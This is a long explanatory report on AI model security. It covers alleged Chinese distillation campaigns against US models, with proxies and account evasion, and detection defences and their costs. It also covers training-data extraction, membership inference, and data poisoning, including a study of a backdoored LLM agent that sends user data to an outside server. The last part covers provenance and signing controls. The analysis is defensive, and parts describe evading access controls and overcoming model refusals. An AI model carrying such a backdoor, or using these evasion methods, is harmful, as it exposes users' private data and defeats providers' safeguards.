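OpenAI made similar accusations to a US House committee. It said DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and used third-party routers to get round access restrictions, according to a statement quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning traces from its Gemini models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists Google among the companies that published evidence against Chinese firms, but according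 to CNAS, Google did not explicitly identify who was responsible.

### The September advisory

In April, White House official Michael Kratsios took up the accusations in a memo describing "industrial-scale" campaigns, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and allege that since at least late 2024 the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

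The advisory describes a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. The companies allegedly also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. They tested the quality of the answers in case a provider was deliberately making them worse.

The advisory also links specific teacher models to specific student models. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. For DeepSeek, the advisory lists 12 US models whose outputs the company allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. That list cannot be right for the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, because it includes GPT-5, which came out that August. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's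 models, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot could have used its outputs without evading access controls.

These problems make the advisory weaker evidence of how much distillation contributed to any one model, but the companies' own accounts still support the claim that distillation took place. Neither Anthropic's post nor the advisory reproduces the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution against them.

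### The replies, and how much distillation explains

The Chinese government has answered the accusations more fully than the companies have. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the news agency. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard.

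The point about US companies has some basis. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. But the US accusation also concerns false accounts and evasion of regional restrictions, and showing that distillation is common doesn't rebut that part.

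Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accuse and have a commercial interest in persuading customers that a cheaper rival is a copy. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold those rivals back. But only the providers can see most of this traffic, so hardly anyone else could make these disclosures. Independent auditors could examine the logs without making customers' conversations public.

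Sources disagree about how much the copying helped. The advisory calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

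Some of the evidence for a large effect is weaker than it looks. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for R1's supervised fine-tuning, and CNAS concludes from the comparison that each company's share of the exchanges would be larger by orders of magnitude. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges. At average length, these contained between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 dataset. The comparison works better for MiniMax, which had about 80 per cent of the exchanges.

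Not every exchange necessarily became training data. According to the advisory, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. That use would also be unauthorised under Anthropic's ban on access from China, but an engineer asking for help with a bug is not distilling a model. Anthropic says the prompts it found differed from normal use in volume and structure, but it does not estimate how much of the traffic was ordinary work.

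CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not have spent so much on distillation unless it worked. Their spending is good evidence that they expected a benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit was. Measuring that directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. As CNAS notes, outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models tend to come closest to US models on practical tasks like coding. Distillation could explain this, but so could a decision to use limited computing power on useful skills.

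Results on smaller models suggest the benefit varies. CNAS reports that Epoch AI found that publicly available distilled models improved on specific benchmarks. IAPS warns that a teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with the student model's earlier training and don't always improve the student. IAPS also says distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, though DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader suggests at least one company thought it could.

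### What defences catch and what they cost

Account linking looks for signs that separate accounts belong to the same operation, such as a shared payment method or requests with matching timing. It suits these campaigns well because it can work even when no single account looks suspicious. But the proxy services replace banned accounts within hours, so providers also try to make new accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, start-ups and security research, which copiers had exploited. Honest applicants for these accounts now have to provide more proof, and a university department that pays for everyone with one card could look like a coordinated network.

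Traffic classifiers look for patterns in requests. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs the agencies recommend watching for, including use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately. An honest company that leaves an AI agent working overnight could show both signs. Even a fairly accurate classifier would make many mistakes. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its classifier flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. A provider could avoid acting against many of those honest accounts by acting only on flagged accounts that are linked to one another.

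Providers can also miss much of the traffic because a customer can reach the same model through the developer, a cloud company such as Amazon, or a service that forwards requests to several providers. Each company sees only part of a campaign. The agencies recommend that these companies share information, but CNAS points out that Amazon promises customers that it won't pass their prompts or the model's outputs to the model's developer. Honest customers with confidential material rely on that promise, so sharing timing and network data would harm them less than sharing the conversations.

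Rate limits stop a copier from collecting everything through a few accounts, but they do little against a copier with thousands of accounts. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, 24,000 accounts could collect 16 million exchanges in a week. A limit of 10 a day would stretch this to about 67 days, but would make the service nearly useless for programming. Limits are more useful if the provider can also link related accounts, because it could then apply one limit to the whole group.

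Hiding or summarising a model's reasoning affects every copier, including those the provider hasn't detected. It removes the most useful training material but leaves the final answers, and a copier can ask the model to reconstruct the missing steps. Honest users also lose the full reasoning, which can help them find where an answer went wrong.

The agencies also recommend changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. A provider could limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style, add controlled noise, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling its owner. This could spoil a training set before the copier notices, although some copiers check for it, according to the advisory. In the example above, a provider that did this to every flagged account would secretly give worse answers to almost 100,000 honest customers, who wouldn't know to appeal. Altered answers could also distort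 safety research, so the agencies advise telling researchers and outside evaluators about the changes.

Copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct querying (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The provider sees only ordinary use by a genuine customer, who later sells the transcript, so the measures above don't help much.

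A watermark could still leave evidence in that case. The provider slightly favours certain tokens according to a secret rule, so that a long enough sample of text shows a statistical pattern. If a student model trained on a lot of watermarked text picks up the pattern, the provider can test for it in the student's answers. The test could detect copying only after it had happened, and paraphrasing or translating the text could weaken the pattern, as the Shanghai researchers' translation of o1's answers might have done. Watermarking usually has little effect on honest users in ordinary prose, where many words would do equally well. Code and short factual answers allow fewer acceptable choices, so the provider must accept a weaker watermark or risk making the answer worse.

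## How a model reveals its own training data

Customers can use a model's answers to recover its training text as well as to copy its behaviour. Memorising a passage helps a model predict the next token in that passage, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise only between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences.

### Why some text stays in the weights

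A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data, such as a speech that appears on thousands of web pages, because each copy pushes the weights towards the same predictions. Larger models also memorise more, according to the research reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

Unusual text also stands out, because a model can't infer it from other text. A model can predict a common sentence without having seen it, because many other sentences teach the same pattern, but it can predict a random account number only by learning that number. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) note in *Truth Serum* that such outliers are the records most vulnerable to privacy attacks, because including them changes the model most.

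A longer prompt tends to draw out more memorised text. A few common words could continue in many ways, while a full paragraph may have appeared in only one document. When Tramèr and colleagues hid a six-digit number in a training text, the number became steadily easier to recover as the attacker knew more of the text before it.

### What counts as extraction

In 2021 a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted hundreds of verbatim training sequences from a language model, some of them rare or sensitive. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had trained it to behave as a chatbot. The longest verbatim string they extracted was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Nasr's team counted an output only if at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, exactly matched text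 that OpenAI had probably used for training. Researchers still use a similar minimum length.

The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities the model gives each correct token. If each probability is 99 per cent, the model will produce all 50 tokens about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 90 per cent per token, it will succeed 0.5 per cent of the time.

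Shorter matches are easier to get but harder to interpret, because a good model can guess a short phrase it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54 per cent of the older passages and 1.84 per cent of the newer ones, which is the false-positive rate. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the single newer passage behind the second figure turned out to be in the training data.

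The same researchers also distinguished what a model has memorised from what a user could realistically extract. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with a book its author published after the model's cutoff. They counted a 50-token stretch as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any stretch of the newer book, excluding that book's quotations from older sources. By that measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a user who tried each stretch 100,000 times could expect to reproduce only 12.3 per cent of the book verbatim. Some of the remaining stretches were so improbable that a user making a thousand attempts a second would need longer than the age of the universe to see one.

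### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. The clearest exception was the first Harry Potter book, which Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost verbatim when given the book's first few words.

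Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They measured success as the number of words in matching blocks of text, divided by the length of the book. They allowed small differences within blocks and counted only blocks of at least 100 words. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

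| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation run | Did the researchers have to overcome refusals first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by risk, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. The researchers also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so the results overstate how much of a typical book can be recovered. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. As a control, they tested a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none could continue even its opening.

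The gap between 95.8 per cent here and 0.74 per cent for Wikipedia therefore comes mostly from what the researchers measured. The first figure is for a very famous book under favourable conditions, and the second is for randomly chosen passages. A low percentage can also amount to a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0 per cent was about 3,200 words. All four companies have since released newer models, and these results don't show how much those models would reproduce.

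*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported similarly high figures with a much looser definition of reproduction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. The researchers counted a word in a book as reproduced if it fell within any match of five or more words, and they combined matches from 100 answers to each summary.

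In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that this measure is invalid. Five-word phrases often match by chance, and Liu and colleagues generated about 100 times as much text as each book contained. The summaries could also reveal the book's wording to the model, although they removed five-word phrases that appeared in the prompt. Cooper adds that Liu and colleagues' paper has no control experiments, but one version describes two, so the complaint may concern a different version.

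The paper's breakdown supports much of the criticism. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on one author and tested them on others, 76.6 per cent of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words. But for GPT-4o, matches of more than 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of *Coraline*, which is hard to explain without memorisation. The study is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can make models reproduce memorised text, but its headline percentages are unreliable.

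### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, a low loss on a record is not enough to show that the model trained on it, because any good model predicts a simple sentence well. The tester has to estimate what the loss would have been without the record. One of the strongest methods trains a set of reference models, half with the record and half without, and fits a distribution to the losses in each group. If ℓ is the loss of the model being tested, the test calculates

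Λ = p(ℓ | record included) / p(ℓ | record absent)

Suppose the loss averages 1.3 in the reference models that were trained on the record and 2.0 in those that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the tested model's loss is 1.2, Λ is about 2,600, which is strong evidence that the record was included. If the averages are instead 1.98 and 2.00, a loss of 1.9 gives a Λ of only about 1.05, which is almost no evidence.

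Large pretraining corpora often resemble the second case. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that a model may see each record only briefly, and that similar text elsewhere in the corpus dilutes the record's effect. If a training document contains almost the same paragraph as the record, it isn't clear whether the record should count as a member. An outsider also can't easily assemble suitable data for the reference models.

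Researchers have disagreed about whether membership inference works at this scale, partly because they ran strong tests only on small models and weaker tests on large ones. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied a strong test to models with up to 1 billion parameters. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. They note that earlier research had already found the weaker tests brittle. Membership inference is therefore a poor way to check ordinary pretraining documents, although AUC is an average and a few records can be much more exposed. Today's leading models are also far larger than the ones in this experiment.

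### Planted records that expose other people's data

An attacker who can add training data may be able to make a model leak more about another record in that data. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. For each target picture, they added copies with the same wrong label to the training data, then used membership inference to determine whether the correctly labelled original was there too. With eight copies per target, they correctly identified 59 per cent of the originals that were present, up from 7 per cent with no copies, while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of those that were absent.

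The mislabelled copies teach the model to mislabel the picture, so training on the correctly labelled original makes a noticeable difference. For one picture of a ship, the model was at least 99.98 per cent confident of the right label whether or not it had trained on the original. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence in that label was between 0.4 and 28.5 per cent with the original and at most 2.4 per cent without it. Extra copies with the right label would have made the original's presence harder to detect, because the model would have recognised the ship either way.

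The attack most affected ordinary pictures that had been almost impossible to identify. For the least exposed 5 per cent, four wrong copies raised the detection rate from 0.1 to 43 per cent. The attacker needs to know roughly what the target record looks like. But in another experiment, an attacker who supplied half the training data made the other party's records easier to identify in general, raising the detection rate from 9 to 16 per cent. Hospitals that train a shared model with their records encrypted from one another would still face this risk, because a dishonest hospital can choose what it contributes.

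The researchers then tried to recover a secret six-digit number from small language models trained on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Without poisoning, they needed a median of 9,018 guesses. The median fell to 230 when they added 64 poisoned passages and could choose the text before the number. When they couldn't choose that text, the same number of poisoned passages reduced the guesses needed by a factor of only about 3.5.

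These models were tiny by current standards, and the 64 passages made up 0.3 per cent of the training data. The 250-document experiments later showed that a much smaller share can plant a backdoor, but they didn't test whether a share that small can expose someone else's record. Differential privacy would limit this kind of attack because it restricts the influence of every record, including the targeted one.

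### A backdoor that sends out user data

Poisoning can also leak information that was never in the training data. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026), Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to contain a backdoor. When a request included certain ordinary words, such as the name of a dementia medicine, the agent retrieved stored information about its user and sent it to an outside server. It did so on 94 to 99 per cent of triggered requests. Triggers of two or more words activated the backdoor on at most 0.3 per cent of general requests.

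The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by less than 1 per cent, so a company that downloaded one would have little reason to be suspicious. Carers for people with dementia would often mention such medicines, so the victims would supply the trigger themselves, as with the file path in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

The experiments used invented user data in an isolated environment. Zhang and Pei also estimated that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details from a fully cooperative user over five turns of conversation. They calculated that figure from separate success rates instead of observing it. It falls to about 0.8 if each turn has only a one in four chance of keeping the attack going.

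### Why developers notice late, and what they can check early

Ordinary evaluations check whether answers are correct and safe, not whether they match the training data. Ahmed and colleagues note that reports on Gemini and Llama models have also included the 50-token test. But a random sample can easily miss a memorised book. A book of 100,000 tokens is one hundred-millionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus, so 10,000 random passages have about a 0.01 per cent chance of including any of it. Even if the corpus holds 1,000 copies of the book, the chance is only about 10 per cent.

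Safety training and output filters make the problem harder to see. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a lot of text from books, while the chatbot version reproduced very little. Fine-tuning the chatbot on Haruki Murakami's novels brought back most of the text from the other books, so the chatbot training had hidden the text without removing it. A filter that blocks answers matching the training text also leaves the weights unchanged, and a thief who copies the weights can run them without the filter.

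Repeated text is one known cause of memorisation, and deduplication removes it before training. Exact matching misses copies that differ by a few words, and lightly edited copies of a private record can still contain the private details. Comparing whole documents misses a passage quoted in many articles. Deduplication also doesn't help with a secret that appears only once.

Developers can measure some of the remaining risk with canaries, random marker strings that they plant in the data before training. Afterwards they rank every possible value of the string by how probable the model finds it:

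exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

For a six-digit number, exposure ranges from 0 to about 19.9 bits. The raw ranking can be misleading, because any model assigns a higher probability to 123456 than to 418463. When Tramèr and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the model with others not trained on the canary, the average exposure rose from 3.1 to 7.4 bits, so the raw ranking had underestimated the leak.

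A canary also provides little evidence about text unlike itself. One random number planted in ordinary prose can't show whether the model has memorised a popular novel, and it may not even show the risk to other random numbers if an attacker can add training data. In the poisoned version of the same experiment, where the attacker also controlled the text before the number, average exposure reached 11.4 bits.

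## Provenance, signing and build controls for data and models

Benchmarks, scanners and canaries test a model after training. Developers can also keep provenance records, starting with the first file they collect. These are verifiable records of where data, code or a model came from and what was done to it. They can expose later tampering and help investigators trace a bad source, but they don't show whether the material was safe to begin with.

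### What official guidance asks for

Much of the current guidance derives from *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which NCSC published in November 2023 with CISA and agencies from 16 other countries. Under these voluntary guidelines, developers should document the sources of their training data and hold suppliers to the standards they apply to other software. They should also compute hashes or signatures of weights, datasets and checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) as soon as they have trained a model. After a compromise, they should be able to restore "a known good state".

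The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) turned the advice into 13 principles. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the whole Code is voluntary. It requires developers to release hashes for any model components they share and to document where and how they obtained public training data. It recommends that this record include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. The Code's reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

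The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based a specification on the Code in April 2025, with 72 provisions that organisations can track (ETSI, 2025). In December it became a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which keeps the Code's rules on hashes and training data almost word for word. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. The standard is voluntary for AI companies unless a contract or a law requires it.

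NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, covers data in more detail. It is also advisory. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encouraged federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

Two of its suggestions offer little protection against backdoors. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" the poisoned examples. Five months later, the 250-document experiment found that adding clean data made little difference to a simple backdoor. The other is to treat abrupt changes in a system's behaviour as a more likely sign of an attack than gradual ones, but a backdoor causes neither until its trigger appears.

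Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these texts with legal force. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention hashes or signatures, so providers can choose their own methods.

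These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and policing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the European Commission now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

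### Hashing and recording the training data

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces an unrelated hash, and the chance that an altered file has the same hash as the original is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A developer can hash each file at collection and again just before training. A match shows that the file has not changed in between, but not that it was harmless when collected.

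Some older hash functions, such as MD5, no longer give this assurance. With MD5, someone can create two different files that have the same hash. A dishonest supplier could then submit a harmless file for review and later deliver a poisoned one with the same hash.

Developers can sign a corpus of billions of documents with a single signature by combining the documents' hashes into a tree. They hash every document, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. They sign that final hash, which changes if any document changes. Confirming that a particular document belongs to a corpus of a billion takes only about 30 further hashes, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

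After collection, software removes duplicates, filters the documents and mixes the sources. These steps change the data by design, so a comparison with the original hashes would fail even if nobody had tampered with it. The developer therefore needs a record of each step, with the hashes of its input, code, settings and output. NSA asks developers to sign the original data and to have anyone who later changes it sign the revision. If the output hash of one step equals the input hash of the next, nobody altered the data between them.

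These records would also reveal an insider's change to the proportions of the sources, as in OpenSSF's example, because the configuration file's hash would no longer match the approved hash.

A signed record proves only that someone with the signing key made a statement about a step. Another person can check whether the statement is true by rerunning the step on the same input. This works well for deduplication and simple filters, which can give the same output every time.

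NSA also recommends storing the records in an append-only log. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the entire log could still rebuild it from that point, so a person outside the team should keep a copy of the latest hash. Under the guidance, developers should check the database's certificate before a training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

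### Controlling the software that builds a model

An AI project may install hundreds of software libraries, many of them only because another library needs them. If a developer asks for "version 2 or later", the installer can accept whatever the publisher releases next. Pinning specifies an exact version instead. The strictest form also lists the hash of every file, including those of indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. This proves that the files haven't changed since the list was made, but it won't catch a file that was already malicious then.

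An isolated build runs on a fresh machine with only the inputs and permissions it needs. If a tool in the build is malicious, it has less to steal or alter. LiteLLM's March compromise spread partly because a tampered scanner could read the project's publishing credentials. Isolation limits the damage but doesn't give outsiders evidence about the finished software.

That evidence can come from a signed record of the source code and tools used in the build. NCSC points developers to Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that grades such records. At its first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it, and at the third, the service also prevents build steps from forging it. The record can prove which source produced a package, but that source may contain malicious code.

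A build is repeatable if the same source and tools always produce an identical file. A second party can then build the file independently and compare hashes. A match is strong evidence that nobody tampered with the first build, unless both parties used the same compromised tool.

Model training is much harder to repeat exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a processor adds numbers can affect the total. Python gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). These differences can grow over many training steps, so two runs can end with different weights, and therefore different hashes, even if nobody tampered with either. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but few would pay for a second full run just to check the first.

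Checking part of a training run takes less compute than repeating all of it. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. An auditor could start from one, train on the recorded data until the next, and see whether the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Ten such checks would use about 1 per cent of the original run's compute. But if an attacker had interfered in only one interval, ten random checks would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. A small change might also fall within the auditor's tolerance for rounding.

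### Signed models and component inventories

To sign a model, the developer lists the hashes of all its files and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The list should cover the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because changing these can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved exactly these files. It protects users against a tampered copy on a download site, but a malicious trainer can still validly sign a backdoored model. If an insider swaps the weights before anyone hashes or signs them, the signature will cover the swapped version, which is a good reason to follow the NCSC's advice and hash the weights as soon as training ends.

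The UK Code and the ETSI standard require only hashes for released components, and describe them as a way to verify authenticity. A hash can do this only if users get it from a source they trust. If it is on the same web page as the model, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. If the model is signed, the attacker would also need the secret key, provided users already have the right public key.

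Developers therefore have to protect that key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need to keep a secret key for years. A publisher logs in, receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, and signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but a thief who takes over the publisher's account can still sign files. The real owner can notice those signatures only by checking the log.

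NSA also recommends signature schemes that would withstand attacks by a quantum computer. Otherwise, a quantum computer that could forge today's common signatures would cast doubt on old records.

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes two kinds of inventory that list what went into a system. A software bill of materials lists every software component, with details such as versions and licences. A machine-learning bill of materials lists the models, datasets, parameters and training configurations.

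When someone announces that a library or dataset is unsafe, a developer with an inventory can search the list instead of asking every team. The inventory doesn't prove that a component is safe, or even that the list is complete. It should include build tools as well as the parts of the finished product. The scanner behind LiteLLM's March compromise was part of the release process, so an inventory of the library's own components might not have included it.

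### File formats that can run code

Loading a model can be dangerous even if nobody prompts it. Many models have been distributed in the pickle format, which Python programmers use to save and restore objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. A malicious file can therefore run an attacker's program as soon as someone loads it, perhaps before any test of the model begins.

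Safetensors, a newer format, stores only data, so the loader copies numbers into memory without running any code from the file. The file starts with the length of a header, followed by the header, which gives the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights.

A valid safetensors file can't run code when someone loads it, unless the loading software has a bug. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor, because a backdoor is in the model's weights. Converting a poisoned pickle file to safetensors would preserve the backdoor, and the conversion could be dangerous, since a program usually has to load the pickle file first. Some models also come with separate Python files, which can run code whatever format the weights are in.

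Like pickle files, TensorFlow models can contain arbitrary code, and NCSC's guidelines cite a demonstration of an attack through a model layer that can hold it. The guidelines advise developers to treat external weights as untrusted code, scan them, and open them in an isolated environment.

### A swapped image, a poisoned page and a malicious package

Three attacks show where these controls work. An attacker can change a web image after a dataset's curator has listed its address, publish a poisoned page and wait for a crawler to collect it, or release a malicious new version of a software library.

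| Control | Swapped image | Poisoned page | Malicious package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Doesn't match the curator's hash | Matches | Doesn't match the pinned hash |
| Signature | Valid for the dataset's list, which hasn't changed | Valid for the collected data | Valid if the attacker has the publisher's signing credentials |
| Processing or build record | Looks normal | Looks normal | Missing if the attacker bypassed the usual build; otherwise may look normal |
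| Inventory | Lists the dataset | Lists the crawl | Lists the library if someone installs it |

A hash reveals a swapped image only if the curator computed the hash before the swap. If a developer computes the first hash after downloading an image that has already been swapped, the hash will match the attacker's version and every later check will pass. NSA therefore asks curators to publish a hash for each item and developers to discard anything that fails the check. It also asks curators to download the items again periodically and remove or flag any whose content has changed.

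This protection can require discarding a lot of data. A developer who applied the rule strictly to the CC-3M image collection in 2023 would have discarded about 62 per cent of the images still online, many of them probably harmless.

The poisoned page passes every check because its records are all accurate. The developer did download the text from the recorded address on the recorded date and process it with approved software. For images and other media, NSA recommends content credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits. But it notes that they don't show whether the content is true.

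The guidance suggests relying on consensus instead, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop an attacker with one site but would be less effective against an operation with many, like the Pravda network. The rule would also remove accurate material that appears in only one place, as specialist knowledge often does.

The NSA also suggests that developers require suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certification, because a supplier that never checked for poisoning could sign it honestly. The guidance advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly to avoid it for now. A hospital with its own fine-tuning data could follow this advice, but a company that trains a general language model depends on the web for much of its text.

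A developer who has pinned an earlier version doesn't get the malicious package, because the installer doesn't download the new version. If the attacker replaces the old file under the same version number, the hash check rejects the replacement. A signature check is less reliable, because an attacker with stolen credentials may be able to produce a valid signature.

Signed build records help with some of these thefts. If the attacker uploads a package directly, as in the March attack on LiteLLM, no genuine record should link it to the project's source code, so users who require such a record can reject the package. But if the attacker takes over the project's normal release process, as in October, the build service may sign a genuine record for a malicious package.

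Pinning stops protecting the developer when someone updates the list. The developer has to accept new versions eventually, if only to get security fixes, and the new hash may belong to a malicious file. Waiting before updating gives other people time to find the problem. Both LiteLLM attacks lasted less than three hours, so a rule to wait one day before accepting any new release would have avoided them. The same rule would delay urgent fixes, so it needs exceptions, and it wouldn't help against malware that goes unnoticed for a week.

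### Tracing a poisoned source after training

If someone reports that a website served poisoned pages throughout March, a developer with the records that the UK Code asks for can search for the site's address and those dates to see whether the pages entered the collected data. The developer also needs a stored copy or a hash of the text to confirm which version of a page it received or to find copies of that text on other sites.

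Filters may have removed some of the pages, so the developer next checks the processing records to see which ones reached a training run. An inventory then shows which models that run produced and which later models used their weights or trained on their output. Without these records, a developer might have to suspect every model trained on any web data from March onwards.

The developer can then go back to the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the poisoned data. Finding that checkpoint requires a record of the order in which the training program read the documents. A list of the dataset's contents shows that the poisoned data was included, but not which checkpoints were saved before the program read it.

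How much work this saves depends on where the poison entered. If it was in the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model is clean and the developer has to repeat only the fine-tuning. If it came from the web, the poisoned documents are probably scattered through the whole pretraining run. If k of them are at random positions, the first appears on average after a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the run.

| Poisoned documents | Average position of the first one | Share of the run to repeat |
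|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

With 250 poisoned documents, returning to a completely clean checkpoint means repeating almost the entire run. The records would still be useful because they show which documents to leave out the second time.

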